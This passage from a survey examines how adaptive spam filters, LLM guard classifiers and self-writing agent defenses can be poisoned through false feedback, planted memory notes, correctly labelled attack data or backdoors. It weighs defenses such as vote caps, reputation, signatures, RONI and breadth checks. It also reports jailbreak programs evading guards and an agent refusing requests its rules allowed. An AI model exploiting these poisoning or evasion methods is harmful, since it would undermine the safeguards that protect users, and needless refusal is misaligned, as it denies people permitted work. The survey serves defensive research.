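Another language model then compared the answers written with and without feedback. In the real conversations where only the answer with feedback fixed the problem, this judge chose that answer 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. Further tests suggested that the judge often missed errors it would have had trouble correcting, and that it gave too much weight to style. This may partly explain the mixed results Liu and colleagues got from users' feedback, since they used a reward model to compare some of their answers.

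The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations. An automatic check decided whether each problem had been fixed, and it agreed well with human annotators on planted errors but poorly on problems from real conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the models feedback on individual answers without retraining them, so they did not show that training on this feedback would produce a better model.

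A thumbs-down carries much less information than a written correction. When told only that something was wrong, the models fixed 3 to 10 percentage points more of the planted errors than they did without feedback. With a full explanation, they fixed 9 to 32 points more. Some complaints apply only to the person who makes them. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found an error. Fewer than half of the real complaints passed the researchers' screening for whether they should change the answer for everyone.

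A language model used to screen feedback for poisoning would have the same difficulty as the judge. If a user corrects an answer on a subject the screening model handles badly, the model may not be able to distinguish a genuine correction from an attacker's false claim.

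## Limiting what any one contributor can change

Operators who can't tell honest corrections from false ones can still limit how much either kind changes the filter. They can do this at four points in the retraining loop, by restricting whose labels count, which examples and rules the filter may learn from, which new versions go into use, and what a report can trigger. Each limit also holds up or discards some honest feedback, which leads to hours of delay, missed threats or extra work.

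### Caps and shrinking weights

The simplest limit is a cap on how many examples one account can add to the training data. Bursztein recommends either a cap or giving a user's reports less weight as they submit more, so that a small group of users or internet addresses can't supply a large share of the data.

*Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor, 2009) studied a sample of user reports from a large mail provider, with about 1.5 million spam reports and 30,000 "not spam" reports a day. Suppose a spammer controls 1,000 accounts at this provider and uses each one to vote "not spam" 100 times a day, while every honest vote comes from a different person.

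| Rule | Total weight of the fake votes | Share of all "not spam" votes |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100,000 | 77% |
| An account's second vote of the day counts 1/2, its third 1/3, and so on | 5,187 | 15% |
| One vote per account per day | 1,000 | 3% |

The cap protects the filter as a whole much better than it protects any single verdict. If 300 people report one spam campaign and all 1,000 fake accounts use their daily votes to mark it legitimate, the fake votes outnumber the complaints by more than three to one. In a filter with 100,000 other examples of each kind, a phrase that occurs only in this campaign would score about 0.23 and look legitimate. Under the cap, the spammer can rescue fewer campaigns and needs 100 times as many accounts to cast the same number of votes, but can buy more accounts.

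A cap also discards honest reports. In the provider's sample, about 10,000 users a day sent 15,000 reports of messages that were clearly spam. A limit of one report per person would have discarded a third of those reports. Most of the discarded reports would have been duplicates, because the 15,000 concerned only about 800 groups of near-identical messages, but a campaign that only one or two people noticed could lose all its reports.

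### Trust that reporters have to earn

A cap gives a new account the same vote as one that has reported spam correctly for years, while a reputation system gives more weight to people whose past reports were right. Vipul Ved Prakash and Adam O'Donnell described an early reputation system in ACM Queue's *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems* (2005). Their company, Cloudmark, turned each reported message into fingerprints, short codes designed to stay the same when a spammer makes small changes to the text. Once several trusted users had reported the same fingerprint, the system blocked matching messages for everyone.

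A report to Cloudmark affects only messages with the same fingerprint, whereas SpamBayes changes the score of every word in a message it learns from. Filling spam with dictionary words would therefore have little effect on how Cloudmark filters the rest of a user's mail. But reports of one spam campaign don't help Cloudmark recognize the next, so some users have to receive and report that one too.

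Cloudmark's white paper *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam* explains how users gained trust. At launch, only a few people picked by the company had high trust, and everyone else started at zero. When trusted users confirmed a report, the system gave a small reward to one of the first people who had made it. Users who disagreed with the trusted majority lost trust faster than they could gain it. A spammer who wanted to unblock an advertisement first had to spend a long time correctly reporting other people's spam.

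Cloudmark kept many of its formulas secret, so Zheleva and colleagues designed and published a similar system. Each user has a trust level t between 0 and 1. A reward, which a user can get at most once a day, raises it to

t + α(1 − t).

Each time the user votes "not spam" on a message that the trusted group has identified as spam, it falls to

t − βt.

If α is 0.1 and a user needs a trust level of 0.9 for their votes to count, a new account has to earn rewards on 22 days. If β is 0.9, one false vote then cuts its trust to 0.09, and the account needs another 21 rewards to recover.

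The spammer would need 22,000 rewards for 1,000 accounts. If the system gives one reward for each of the 800 groups of spam a day, a spammer who wins a tenth of the rewards needs 275 days. Spammers can earn rewards faster by reporting their own spam, because they know about it before anyone else and can be first to report it. Zheleva and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding a random selection of the early reporters.

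Relying on trusted users reduces how much spam gets reported. In a test on real reports, 34,803 trusted users, fewer than 1 percent of the provider's accounts, reported 43.8 percent of the spam groups that had got past the existing filter. That figure includes groups reported by only one trusted user. Coverage dropped significantly when more than one had to agree, which a real system would need as protection against a single dishonest member. Trusted users did report faster, sending 92 percent of their reports within a day, compared with 83.5 percent for other users, but the researchers had selected them partly for speed.

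Nobody was trying to manipulate the system during that test, so Zheleva and colleagues also simulated 1,000 users, 15 percent of them malicious. The malicious users voted for spam 70 percent of the time and reported it correctly the other 30 percent to build trust.

| α (gain after a reward) | β (loss after a false vote) | Malicious share of the trusted group | Honest users who became trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
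| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |

In the last row, malicious users make up nearly the same share of the trusted group as of the whole population, so the trust levels give almost no protection. The strictest setting kept them out but also excluded 22 percent of honest users. Attackers who reported correctly most of the time still got in under that setting, but they stayed below 20 percent of the trusted group when they held a small share of all accounts.

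Trusted attackers can also do damage by not reporting spam. If blocking a campaign takes reports from a fixed share of the trusted group, every member who stops reporting makes that share harder to reach. And because only false "not spam" votes lower a user's trust, an account that reports everything as spam may never lose trust. Zheleva and colleagues think such reports matter little for personal emails, which nobody else receives, but could get newsletters blocked.

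*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tests a similar control on data from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X where users write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. The method learns how much weight each rater deserves. The experiment used real ratings from 172,780 active raters, but replaced those of between 1,000 and 100,000 raters with simulated votes cast by ideology, at random or always as "helpful". When 1,000 raters were corrupted, their average weight was 0.475, compared with 1.0 for honest raters, so together they still counted as much as 475 honest raters. The corrupted raters in this experiment did not coordinate their votes.

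Coordinated raters can choose which notes to rate. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) examines a safeguard that recalculates a note's score using only ratings the system requested, and holds the note back if the new score differs too much from the original. Attackers can't choose when the system will request a rating, so manipulation takes more effort. But such safeguards may also delay helpful notes, giving misleading posts more time to spread.

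Removing fake ratings doesn't help much if there are few real ones. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied a public registry where users rate AI agents, and flagged raters whose accounts appeared to get their money from a common source. Without the flagged ratings, many of the agents had no rating.

Looking for accounts that behave alike, as Ramachandran and colleagues did to find voting bots, can also backfire, because honest mail users who report the same scam behave alike too. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested a defense that gives less weight to participants whose contributions are very similar, for hospitals that train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. The defense stopped identical fake hospitals even when they were the majority. But when the fakes added random noise, they became less alike than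 the real hospitals, and five fakes ended up with all the weight.

### Signed records

A signature can prove that an entry reached a system through the proper channel. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) tested this on an AI agent that answers employees' questions about company policy from stored notes. The server uses a secret key to sign each note that arrives in the normal way, and the agent ignores notes without a valid signature. Signatures reduced the success rate of attackers who wrote false notes directly into the database from 93 to 100 percent down to zero. The agent answered 90 percent of ordinary questions correctly both with and without signatures.

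The signatures did not stop a logged-in employee from planting a false note through the normal channel. To limit what such a person can do, Sharma has the agent find the 20 most relevant notes and answer the question five times, each time from five notes drawn at random. A language model classifies each answer, and the most common verdict wins. One false note among the 20 has a 25 percent chance of being in any given draw. The chance that it is in at least three of the five draws is

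10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.104.

This is an upper limit on how often a single false note should win. In 450 trials, a single false note won 8 percent of the time. With three false notes, the limit rises to 68 percent. In a smaller store with ten honest notes, three false ones won 93 percent of the time. Random draws also leave out useful notes, so correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 90 to 85 percent. The agent also had to write five answers to each question.

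Signatures on user feedback would have the same weakness. A signature can prove which account cast a vote, but not that the vote was honest. Signatures would also not have stopped the attack on SED, the system that writes its own security rules, because SED wrote the harmful rule itself and would have signed it.

### Testing each message before learning from it

Controls on who may vote can't stop the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, because the attack needs no false votes. Nelson and colleagues proposed an admission check called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which a new message must pass before it can change the filter. RONI measures how each message would affect the filter's accuracy.

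RONI takes 20 messages from the existing training data to train a small filter and another 50 to test it. It trains the filter once without the new message and once with it, then counts how many more test messages the second version gets wrong. It repeats this with five different samples and averages the results. If the average increase in errors is too large, RONI keeps the new message out of the training data. The small samples make the effect easy to see, since one message among 10,000 would hardly change the results.

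The researchers tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, each repeated 15 times. Every attack message caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, out of about 25 in the test sample, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 more. Any cutoff between these two numbers catches every attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam.

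The test was small. A method that wrongly rejects 2 percent of ordinary spam would still have about a 9 percent chance of making no mistakes on 120 messages. RONI also assumes the existing training data are mostly clean. It could not distinguish the focused attack from ordinary spam, because that attack targets a future message and the test sample contains only old mail.

An example submitted in good faith can also fail the test. A new scam written like an ordinary business letter shares many words with legitimate mail, so learning from it is likely to cause some false positives at first. But this is the kind of spam a filter most needs to learn about.

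RONI needs ten training runs for each message. That takes little time with a word-counting filter and 20 messages, but a guard classifier like Sangfor's takes about 16 hours per round, so the test would have to use a much smaller model in its place.

### Checking how much a rule would block

A system that writes rules can test the rules instead of the examples it learns from. Noor and Jiang tried two ways to stop SED from learning that adding people to a channel is always dangerous. In one, as in Membrane, they gave the rule-writing model the attack and a matched harmless example to show what the rule should still allow.

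The other was an automatic breadth check. Before SED saves a rule, a language model writes eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action as in the attack, such as adding one colleague or inviting an outside partner. A rule counts as too broad if it would reject these requests, or if it forbids adding or inviting people regardless of who asked. The check sends such a rule back for rewriting, up to twice. A rewritten rule passes if it still detects the original attack and is no longer too broad.

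Both methods restored much of the agent's ability to carry out legitimate requests after a poisoned episode:

| Legitimate tasks completed | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| After poisoning, with no control | 52% | 44% |
| With a matched harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| With the breadth check | 88% | 60% |

Neither method was better on both models, and the difference on Nemotron could be due to chance. However, the breadth check covered more situations on Nemotron. The agent added several people at once in eight of ten runs with the check, but in only three of ten with a single matched example. The check also needs no human labor, whereas someone has to choose or write the matched example.

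In the ten Nemotron runs with the breadth check, 15 of the 25 proposed rules were narrow enough from the start. The check narrowed nine others enough, but the last one was still too broad after two attempts. When this happens, the system keeps the narrowest version that detects the attack, which favors security over usefulness. Even a well-written rule didn't always help, because the agent sometimes refused a request that the rule allowed but that looked much like the attack.

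These controls hardly reduce protection. The original attack failed in all 60 attempts with either method on both models. CAITLYN, the system from Liang and colleagues, has stricter checks and loses more protection. A new CAITLYN rule must match every sample of the attack that prompted it and may flag at most one of five harmless samples. A rule that wrongly blocks a tenth of all harmless content would pass the harmless-sample test 92 percent of the time, so CAITLYN also has a later filter that removes overly broad rules.

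In the main experiment, 59 of 77 attempts to learn from a missed attack produced no rule. The other 18 produced 24 rules, and the later filter removed all but four. Those four reduced the success rate of new attacks from 77–80 percent to about 39 percent, with slight variation between agents.

CAITLYN also limits how often it learns, so that attackers can't run up its costs by sending large numbers of unusual inputs. By default, it makes at most ten learning attempts a day, at least an hour apart. At that pace, 77 attempts would take eight days. But an attacker might be able to use up the day's ten attempts on harmless but unusual inputs just before launching a real attack.

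### Tests before release

Poisoned data that pass every earlier check may still cause visible mistakes in the finished filter. Bursztein recommends a golden dataset, a fixed collection of known attacks and normal content that a new version must classify correctly before it goes into use. Sangfor's release rules apply this kind of test by requiring good scores on both new and old threats.

A fixed collection has the same blind spot as RONI and also gets out of date, so an operator has to keep adding new examples. If these come from users' reports, an attacker may be able to influence the test as well as the training. Paying people to label the examples is safer but adds labor.

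An operator can also run the new version on live traffic while the old one still makes the decisions, which Bursztein calls a dark launch. This covers current messages on subjects that the golden dataset may lack, but it shows only where the two versions disagree, and somebody has to decide which one is right. If they disagree on 0.1 percent of a million messages a day, that leaves 1,000 messages a day to judge, or at least a sample of them. A third option is to give the new version to a small share of users, which limits any damage to those users.

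CAITLYN silently tests the rules it generates from suspicious behavior without a sample of the attack. Such a rule can't block anything until it has completed 50 scans or seven days with no false positives and at least one confirmed attack. Fifty scans are a weak test for rare mistakes, because a rule that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless content has about a 36 percent chance of getting through them without an error.

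Silent trials delay every update. In the running-center model with η = 0.1 and a drift of 0.02 a day, a week's trial would increase the lag from 0.2 to 0.34. The extra lag may be acceptable for gradual drift, but a three-day spam campaign would end before the filter could start to block it. An operator could use a short trial for a narrow change and a longer one for a change that affects many verdicts.

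If a bad version is released, the operator can roll back to an earlier one, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. A rollback removes whatever the filter learned correctly in the meantime, so known threats can get through again until the next retraining. Systems that store verdicts or rules separately lose less. When trusted users mark a blocked message as legitimate, Cloudmark can remove that message's fingerprint within seconds and leave everything else in place. Sharma's signed notes are much harder to repair if someone steals the secret key, because replacing the key invalidates every note signed with the old one.

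### Moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the poisoned data in place and adjusting the filter's thresholds to compensate. The dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail, but it tends to raise the scores of spam too. If spam still scores higher than legitimate mail, new thresholds might separate the two again.

This method, the dynamic threshold defense, trains SpamBayes on half of the training data and scores the other half. For any possible threshold t, it then calculates

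g(t) = S(t) / [S(t) + H(t)],

where S(t) is the number of spam messages that score below t and H(t) is the number of legitimate messages that score above it. Both are on the wrong side of the threshold. The method puts the boundary between "ham" and "unsure" where g(t) is 0.05, so that spam makes up only 5 percent of the messages on the wrong side. It puts the boundary between "unsure" and "spam" where g(t) is 0.95. The researchers also tried 0.10 and 0.90, which give a narrower "unsure" range.

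In a preliminary test, the filter never classified a legitimate message as spam, however strong the attack, and marked only a moderate number as unsure. It also marked almost all the spam as unsure, even when the attacker supplied only 1 percent of the training messages. The defense needs no extra labor and causes no delay, but a user would have to look through nearly all the spam, which is often what the spammer wants.

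### What a report may set off

False reports do the most immediate damage when a system punishes people automatically. Bursztein advises against tying penalties directly to feedback. The operator should first assess whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence. For instance, a sudden wave of one-star ratings could start an investigation of an app without lowering its rank. However, a harmful app stays up longer while the operator checks.

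Cloudmark takes a similar approach when its trusted users disagree. Some messages, usually newsletters, kept moving back and forth across the spam threshold. The system now marks such messages as contested and lets each recipient's software decide by other means. This prevents one group of users from imposing its view on everyone, but a spammer with enough trusted accounts might be able to stop the shared system from blocking an advertisement just by creating a lasting disagreement.

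A human can also confirm each new threat before the filter learns from it. Cloudmark accepts that expert supervision resists false feedback, but argues that it can't keep up with the volume and that experts miss spam in languages they don't read. Grouping similar messages reduces the work. The 1.5 million daily reports that Zheleva and colleagues studied formed about 6,800 groups. At one minute per group, reviewing them would take 113 hours a day, or the work of about 14 people. Sangfor's team has far fewer cases to confirm and spends about two hours on each round of retraining.

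A company might save labor by letting a language model decide, using reviewers' comments as input. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) found that fabricated reviewer comments can reverse a model's correct verdicts on hate speech, so the company would at least have to verify who the reviewers are.

Real reviewers can still approve a harmful update if they check only the label, which was correct in the attacks on both SpamBayes and SED. They also have to consider what the system will learn from the example, which is easiest when the system writes its rules in plain language. CAITLYN does not share rules between installations by default. If users turn sharing on, human experts examine each rule before it reaches anyone else. A neural classifier has no readable rules, so its reviewers have to judge an update by its training examples and test results.

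## Whether the weakness comes with adaptation itself

All of these limits reduce an attacker's influence, but none removes it. Barreno and colleagues called adaptability itself a vulnerability, and Huang and colleagues see a "structural tension" between rapid adaptation and robustness. The argument behind this view has five premises:

1. To follow new attacks, a filter has to change in response to data from the field.
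2. Attackers supply or shape some of that data.
3. The filter can't reliably recognize their part when it learns.
4. An attacker can afford enough of it to change the filter's decisions.
5. Somebody gains from the change.

If all five are true of a filter, someone can profitably manipulate it. To prevent this, an operator has to make at least one of them false.

### Learning from attacks the owner generates

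A filter's owner could avoid training on outside data by generating the attacks. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard classifier this way in *DARWIN*. Their attack program keeps a pool of disguises for harmful prompts and combines or alters them to make new ones. A new disguise enters the pool only if it works at least 80 percent of the time against a small language model. The pool grew from 50 disguises to 200.

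The guard trained for 20 rounds, with 500 examples in each round. In every round, the program disguised known harmful and harmless prompts, trying up to 20 times to make the current guard misjudge each one. Each disguised prompt kept the label of the original, so no labels came from users or from the guard's own verdicts. Another language model checked that the disguise hadn't changed what the prompt asked for.

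The finished guard caught an average of 95.0 percent of the harmful prompts in nine public tests, compared with 89.0 percent for the best existing guard. A version trained on a fixed set of disguises caught 89.6 percent, so adaptation helped even without users' data. The guard also accepted nearly all ordinary harmless questions and 80 percent of a harder set that resembled harmful ones. Acceptance of the harder set fell to 59 percent when Qi and colleagues left the harmless training prompts undisguised, because the guard then learned to treat the disguises themselves as signs of harm.

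Such a guard still misses attacks that its owner didn't think of. Qi and colleagues kept some families of jailbreak out of training and then tested the guard on them. An early version missed 54 percent of these prompts and the final version missed 26 percent. The test prompts were not adapted to the guard, so a determined attacker might get more past it.

It would probably also miss new kinds of harm. The harmful prompts came from an existing collection, so the guard learned to detect new disguises for harms it could already detect. Sangfor learned from customer complaints that its guard was letting gambling requests through, and a program that only disguises old prompts would not have found this.

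The guard did use some outside data, because the attacking program collected ideas from technical documents, online discussions and safety reports. Without new outside ideas, the program's success rate against the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.2 to 52.0 percent. Someone could publish misleading ideas for the program to collect, although the owner would still choose the prompts and labels. This would give an attacker much less control than submitting training examples, but Qi and colleagues didn't test how much damage it could do.

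### True labels that still mislead

An operator who uses outside data can stop many false votes by checking the labels, but checking would not have stopped the attacks on SpamBayes, Rapid Response or SED, because the labels in those attacks were correct.

*Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proves that an attacker can force mistakes on any program that learns worm signatures, even if every label is correct. Suppose a worm's true signature is a set of n byte patterns that must all be present. The attacker hides each one in a group of r patterns that seem equally likely to belong to the signature, which leaves rⁿ possible signatures. After classifying each sample, the program learns the correct label and updates its signature.

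The attacker can choose the samples so that any program without random choices makes at least

n log₂ r

mistakes. Roughly, each mistake only halves the number of candidates for one of the n patterns. A program that makes random choices can still expect at least half as many mistakes.

The number is much larger if the operator refuses to accept one kind of error. For a signature of 10 patterns, each hidden among 16 candidates, the limits are:

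| What the operator requires | Mistakes the attacker can force |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond learning quickly | At least 40 |
| No false positives | At least 150 missed worm samples |
| No false negatives | At least 1.1 trillion false positives |

These limits are weaker when the worm looks very different from normal traffic. If at most half of the true patterns ever occur together in normal traffic, the limit of 40 falls to 4 for a common type of classifier. Venkataraman and colleagues point out that the mistakes eventually stop, because the true signature stays the same while the program learns. But an attacker can start the process again by releasing a new worm.

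Inspecting the examples has limits too. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), nobody can tell a planted backdoor trigger from a natural feature of the data without strong assumptions about the data. In one large image collection, a tennis ball works as a trigger although no attacker put it there. A check strict enough to remove every possible trigger would also remove features a classifier legitimately uses.

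Poisoning is even harder to recognize when the data drifts over time. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) studied learners that train on one batch of data after another, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous model. If an attacker poisons a constant share of the batches and can shift their average, then for some problems no choice of penalty guarantees that the learner will reach the right answer, because the poisoned shift looks just like a real change in the data.

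Hu and Duan proved that a defense can succeed against a weaker attacker, one who poisons only a limited number of batches or adds only limited noise that averages to zero. When few batches are poisoned, it is hard to tell whether a large update comes from a poisoned batch pulling a good model away or a clean batch pulling a poisoned model back. Their defense for this case compares two successive updates in a way that cancels the effect of everything before them, then rejects a batch if the result is too large.

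### How much poison is enough

An attacker whom nobody recognizes may still be too weak to matter. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a general limit. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to judge an input correctly, then no learner with N training examples can tolerate more than roughly

N / n

poisoned ones. They proved this for several simple kinds of data, but it remains a conjecture in general.

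Suppose a filter has 100,000 training examples and needs five on a subject to judge it. If one example in ten is about the subject, n is about 50 and the filter might tolerate about 2,000 poisoned examples. If only one in a thousand is, n is about 5,000 and the limit falls to about 20. This fits the earlier experiments, in which rare words and narrow subjects were the easiest targets for attackers.

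The conjecture also implies that a learner that needs fewer examples can tolerate more poison. One defense divides the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote, so a poisoned example can mislead only one model. If each model needs little data, the operator can train more of them. By helping the models learn more from each example, Wang and colleagues doubled the amount of poison this defense provably tolerates on one image collection and tripled it on another.

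Efficient learning therefore creates a weakness only when the operator uses it to respond early. Suppose a guard needs five reports to learn a new jailbreak, and ten arrive each day. If the operator retrains after the first five, N/n is 1, and a single poisoned report might mislead the guard. If the operator waits ten days, there are 100 reports and the limit is about 20, but attackers have had that time to use the jailbreak.

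### Doing nearly as well as the best expert

Barreno and colleagues suggested a defense that works even if the attacker controls all the data. The operator runs several classifiers, called experts, which might use different features or training methods. For each message, the system chooses an expert at random, favoring those with more weight. Once it learns the right answer, it lowers the weight of every expert that was wrong.

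The system's regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best single expert, which nobody can identify until the end. With M experts and K messages, a standard method keeps the expected regret to at most

√(K ln M / 2).

For 10 experts and 100,000 messages, this is about 339 mistakes, or 0.34 percent of the messages. The percentage approaches zero as the number of messages grows. Even an attacker who writes every message can't break this guarantee, so the attacker has to find attacks that work against the whole set of experts.

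But if the best expert misjudges 20,000 of the messages, the system may misjudge 20,339 and still meet the guarantee. The best expert could easily do that badly if all the experts learn from the same poisoned feedback. Barreno and colleagues point out that the operator can add a new expert to deal with a successful attack, but this helps only after somebody has noticed the attack.

The guarantee also counts every mistake equally, so the 339 extra mistakes could all be bids from one company. The system needs the right answer after each message to adjust the weights. If it takes users' votes as the answer, a voting campaign will raise the weight of whichever expert the attacker has fooled.

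Regret is even less informative when the attacker reacts to the filter. Suppose spammers watch which expert the system uses first. If it is expert A, they switch permanently to a disguise that defeats every expert, and otherwise they leave. A system that starts with A will do badly forever, even though starting with expert B would have made the spammers leave. Its regret is still zero, because every expert does just as badly on the same messages.

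*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) uses a similar example to argue for a different measure, policy regret. Policy regret compares the system's losses with what the system would have lost if it had used another expert from the start and the attacker had responded to that expert instead. The paper proves that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every attacker with unlimited memory. If the attacker reacts only to recent choices, the learner can keep policy regret low by keeping each choice for longer than the attacker remembers, which means adapting more slowly.

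An opponent cannot profit from steering a learner that has low swap regret, which means the learner could not have done much better by consistently replacing one of its choices with another. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that, in the long run, an opponent can gain no more per round from such a learner than by committing to one fixed strategy and letting the learner respond as well as possible. When the learner has only two options, low ordinary regret is enough.

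*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that if a learner lacks low swap regret, an opponent can do better in some game by steering it. These results are the best evidence that adaptation alone doesn't make a system exploitable. But they apply to simple repeated games in which the learner sees its true losses, and false labels would hide those losses from a filter. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also shows that the protection can take a very long time to take effect.

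### When poisoning is worth the trouble

An attacker who can poison a filter may have no reason to, because evading it can take very little effort. Barreno and colleagues observed that most known attacks by spammers relied on evasion. In one test by Qi and colleagues, an attacking program got 99.7 percent of harmful requests past Qwen3Guard, a fixed guard, with an average of 2.7 attempts per request. It got 99.2 percent past another fixed guard, YuFeng-XGuard, with an average of 3.7 attempts.

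To poison a guard, an attacker has to get examples into its training data, wait for the next update and hope the update has the intended effect. An attacker who wants only one harmful answer would do better to try a few more ways of disguising the request. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who expects to use the resulting weakness many times.

Exploiting the learning also makes sense for an attacker who wants harmless inputs blocked. A dishonest contractor can't use evasion to block a rival's bid, because the rival writes the bid. Barreno and colleagues describe one way to get a legitimate computer blocked without changing a classifier. If a network defense blocks every computer that appears to send attacks, an attacker can fake attacks from the legitimate computer's address. But the list of blocked addresses changes in response to new data, so the defense as a whole is still adaptive.

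### The claimed three-way dilemma

Huang and colleagues concluded from their attacks on Rapid Response that such systems can't simultaneously adapt quickly to new threats, generalize well enough to remain useful, and resist tampering with their training data. They argue that multiplying a few examples also multiplies an attacker's influence, and that attackers can exploit what a guard has learned from harmless prompts.

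They offer no proof, and they don't define how fast, useful or resistant a system would have to be. The claim rests on their experiments, which give it mixed support. Replacing the model that writes the training examples stopped one attack completely, so that attack depended on the original model. But they could still plant a backdoor by bypassing the model and putting poisoned examples directly into the training data. A better model would therefore not help if an attacker found another way to add poisoned examples.

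There seems to be no published reply to the claim, but other research bears on it. Hu and Duan's result is the closest to a theorem. It shows a conflict between following changes and rejecting poison, but only for one family of learners, and it doesn't consider whether a guard remains useful. Granziol proved a different trade-off in a model of very wide neural networks. Making a network less sensitive to small input changes weakens the poison but always reduces how closely the network can fit its training data.

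The conjecture by Wang and colleagues, however, implies that better learners can be both quicker and more robust than today's. The breadth check for SED also restored much of the agent's usefulness with almost no loss of protection. If existing systems had already reached a strict limit, that improvement should have reduced protection more. The dilemma reasonably describes current designs, but nobody has shown that it applies to all possible ones.

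### A frozen filter is exploitable too

If an operator never updates a filter, an evasion that works once keeps working. Qi and colleagues saved versions of their guard and their attacking program at several stages and tested them against each other. A later attacking program succeeded 84 percent of the time against an early guard, while later guards resisted the earlier attacks better.

Some failures may be unavoidable even in filters that don't learn. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns defenses that process a prompt before it reaches a language model. It proves that such a defense can't eliminate every failure if it preserves the model's usefulness and its output changes only slightly when the prompt changes slightly. The theorem doesn't establish how hard the remaining failures are to find.

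Adaptation changes an attacker's costs. Suppose a spammer plans 50 campaigns and spends $200 to find each disguise that gets past the filter. An adaptive filter learns to block a disguise after one campaign, but the spammer can spend $500 on false votes to keep that disguise working for ten campaigns.

| Filter | Spammer's total cost |
|---|---|
| Frozen | $200 |
| Adaptive, without poisoning | $10,000 |
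| Adaptive, with poisoning | $3,500 |

Poisoning saves the spammer $6,500, but the adaptive filter still costs them far more than the frozen one. The result would be different if poisoning could make the filter accept undisguised spam, or if the attacker were the dishonest contractor, who can't teach a frozen filter to block a rival's bid.

An operator can combine a frozen filter with one that learns to rule out one of these dangers. If the system blocks a message whenever either filter flags it, poisoning can't let in anything the frozen filter would have caught, but it can still get harmless mail blocked. If the system blocks only messages that both filters flag, poisoning can't block anything the frozen filter would have accepted, but new attacks that get past the frozen filter will always reach the inbox.
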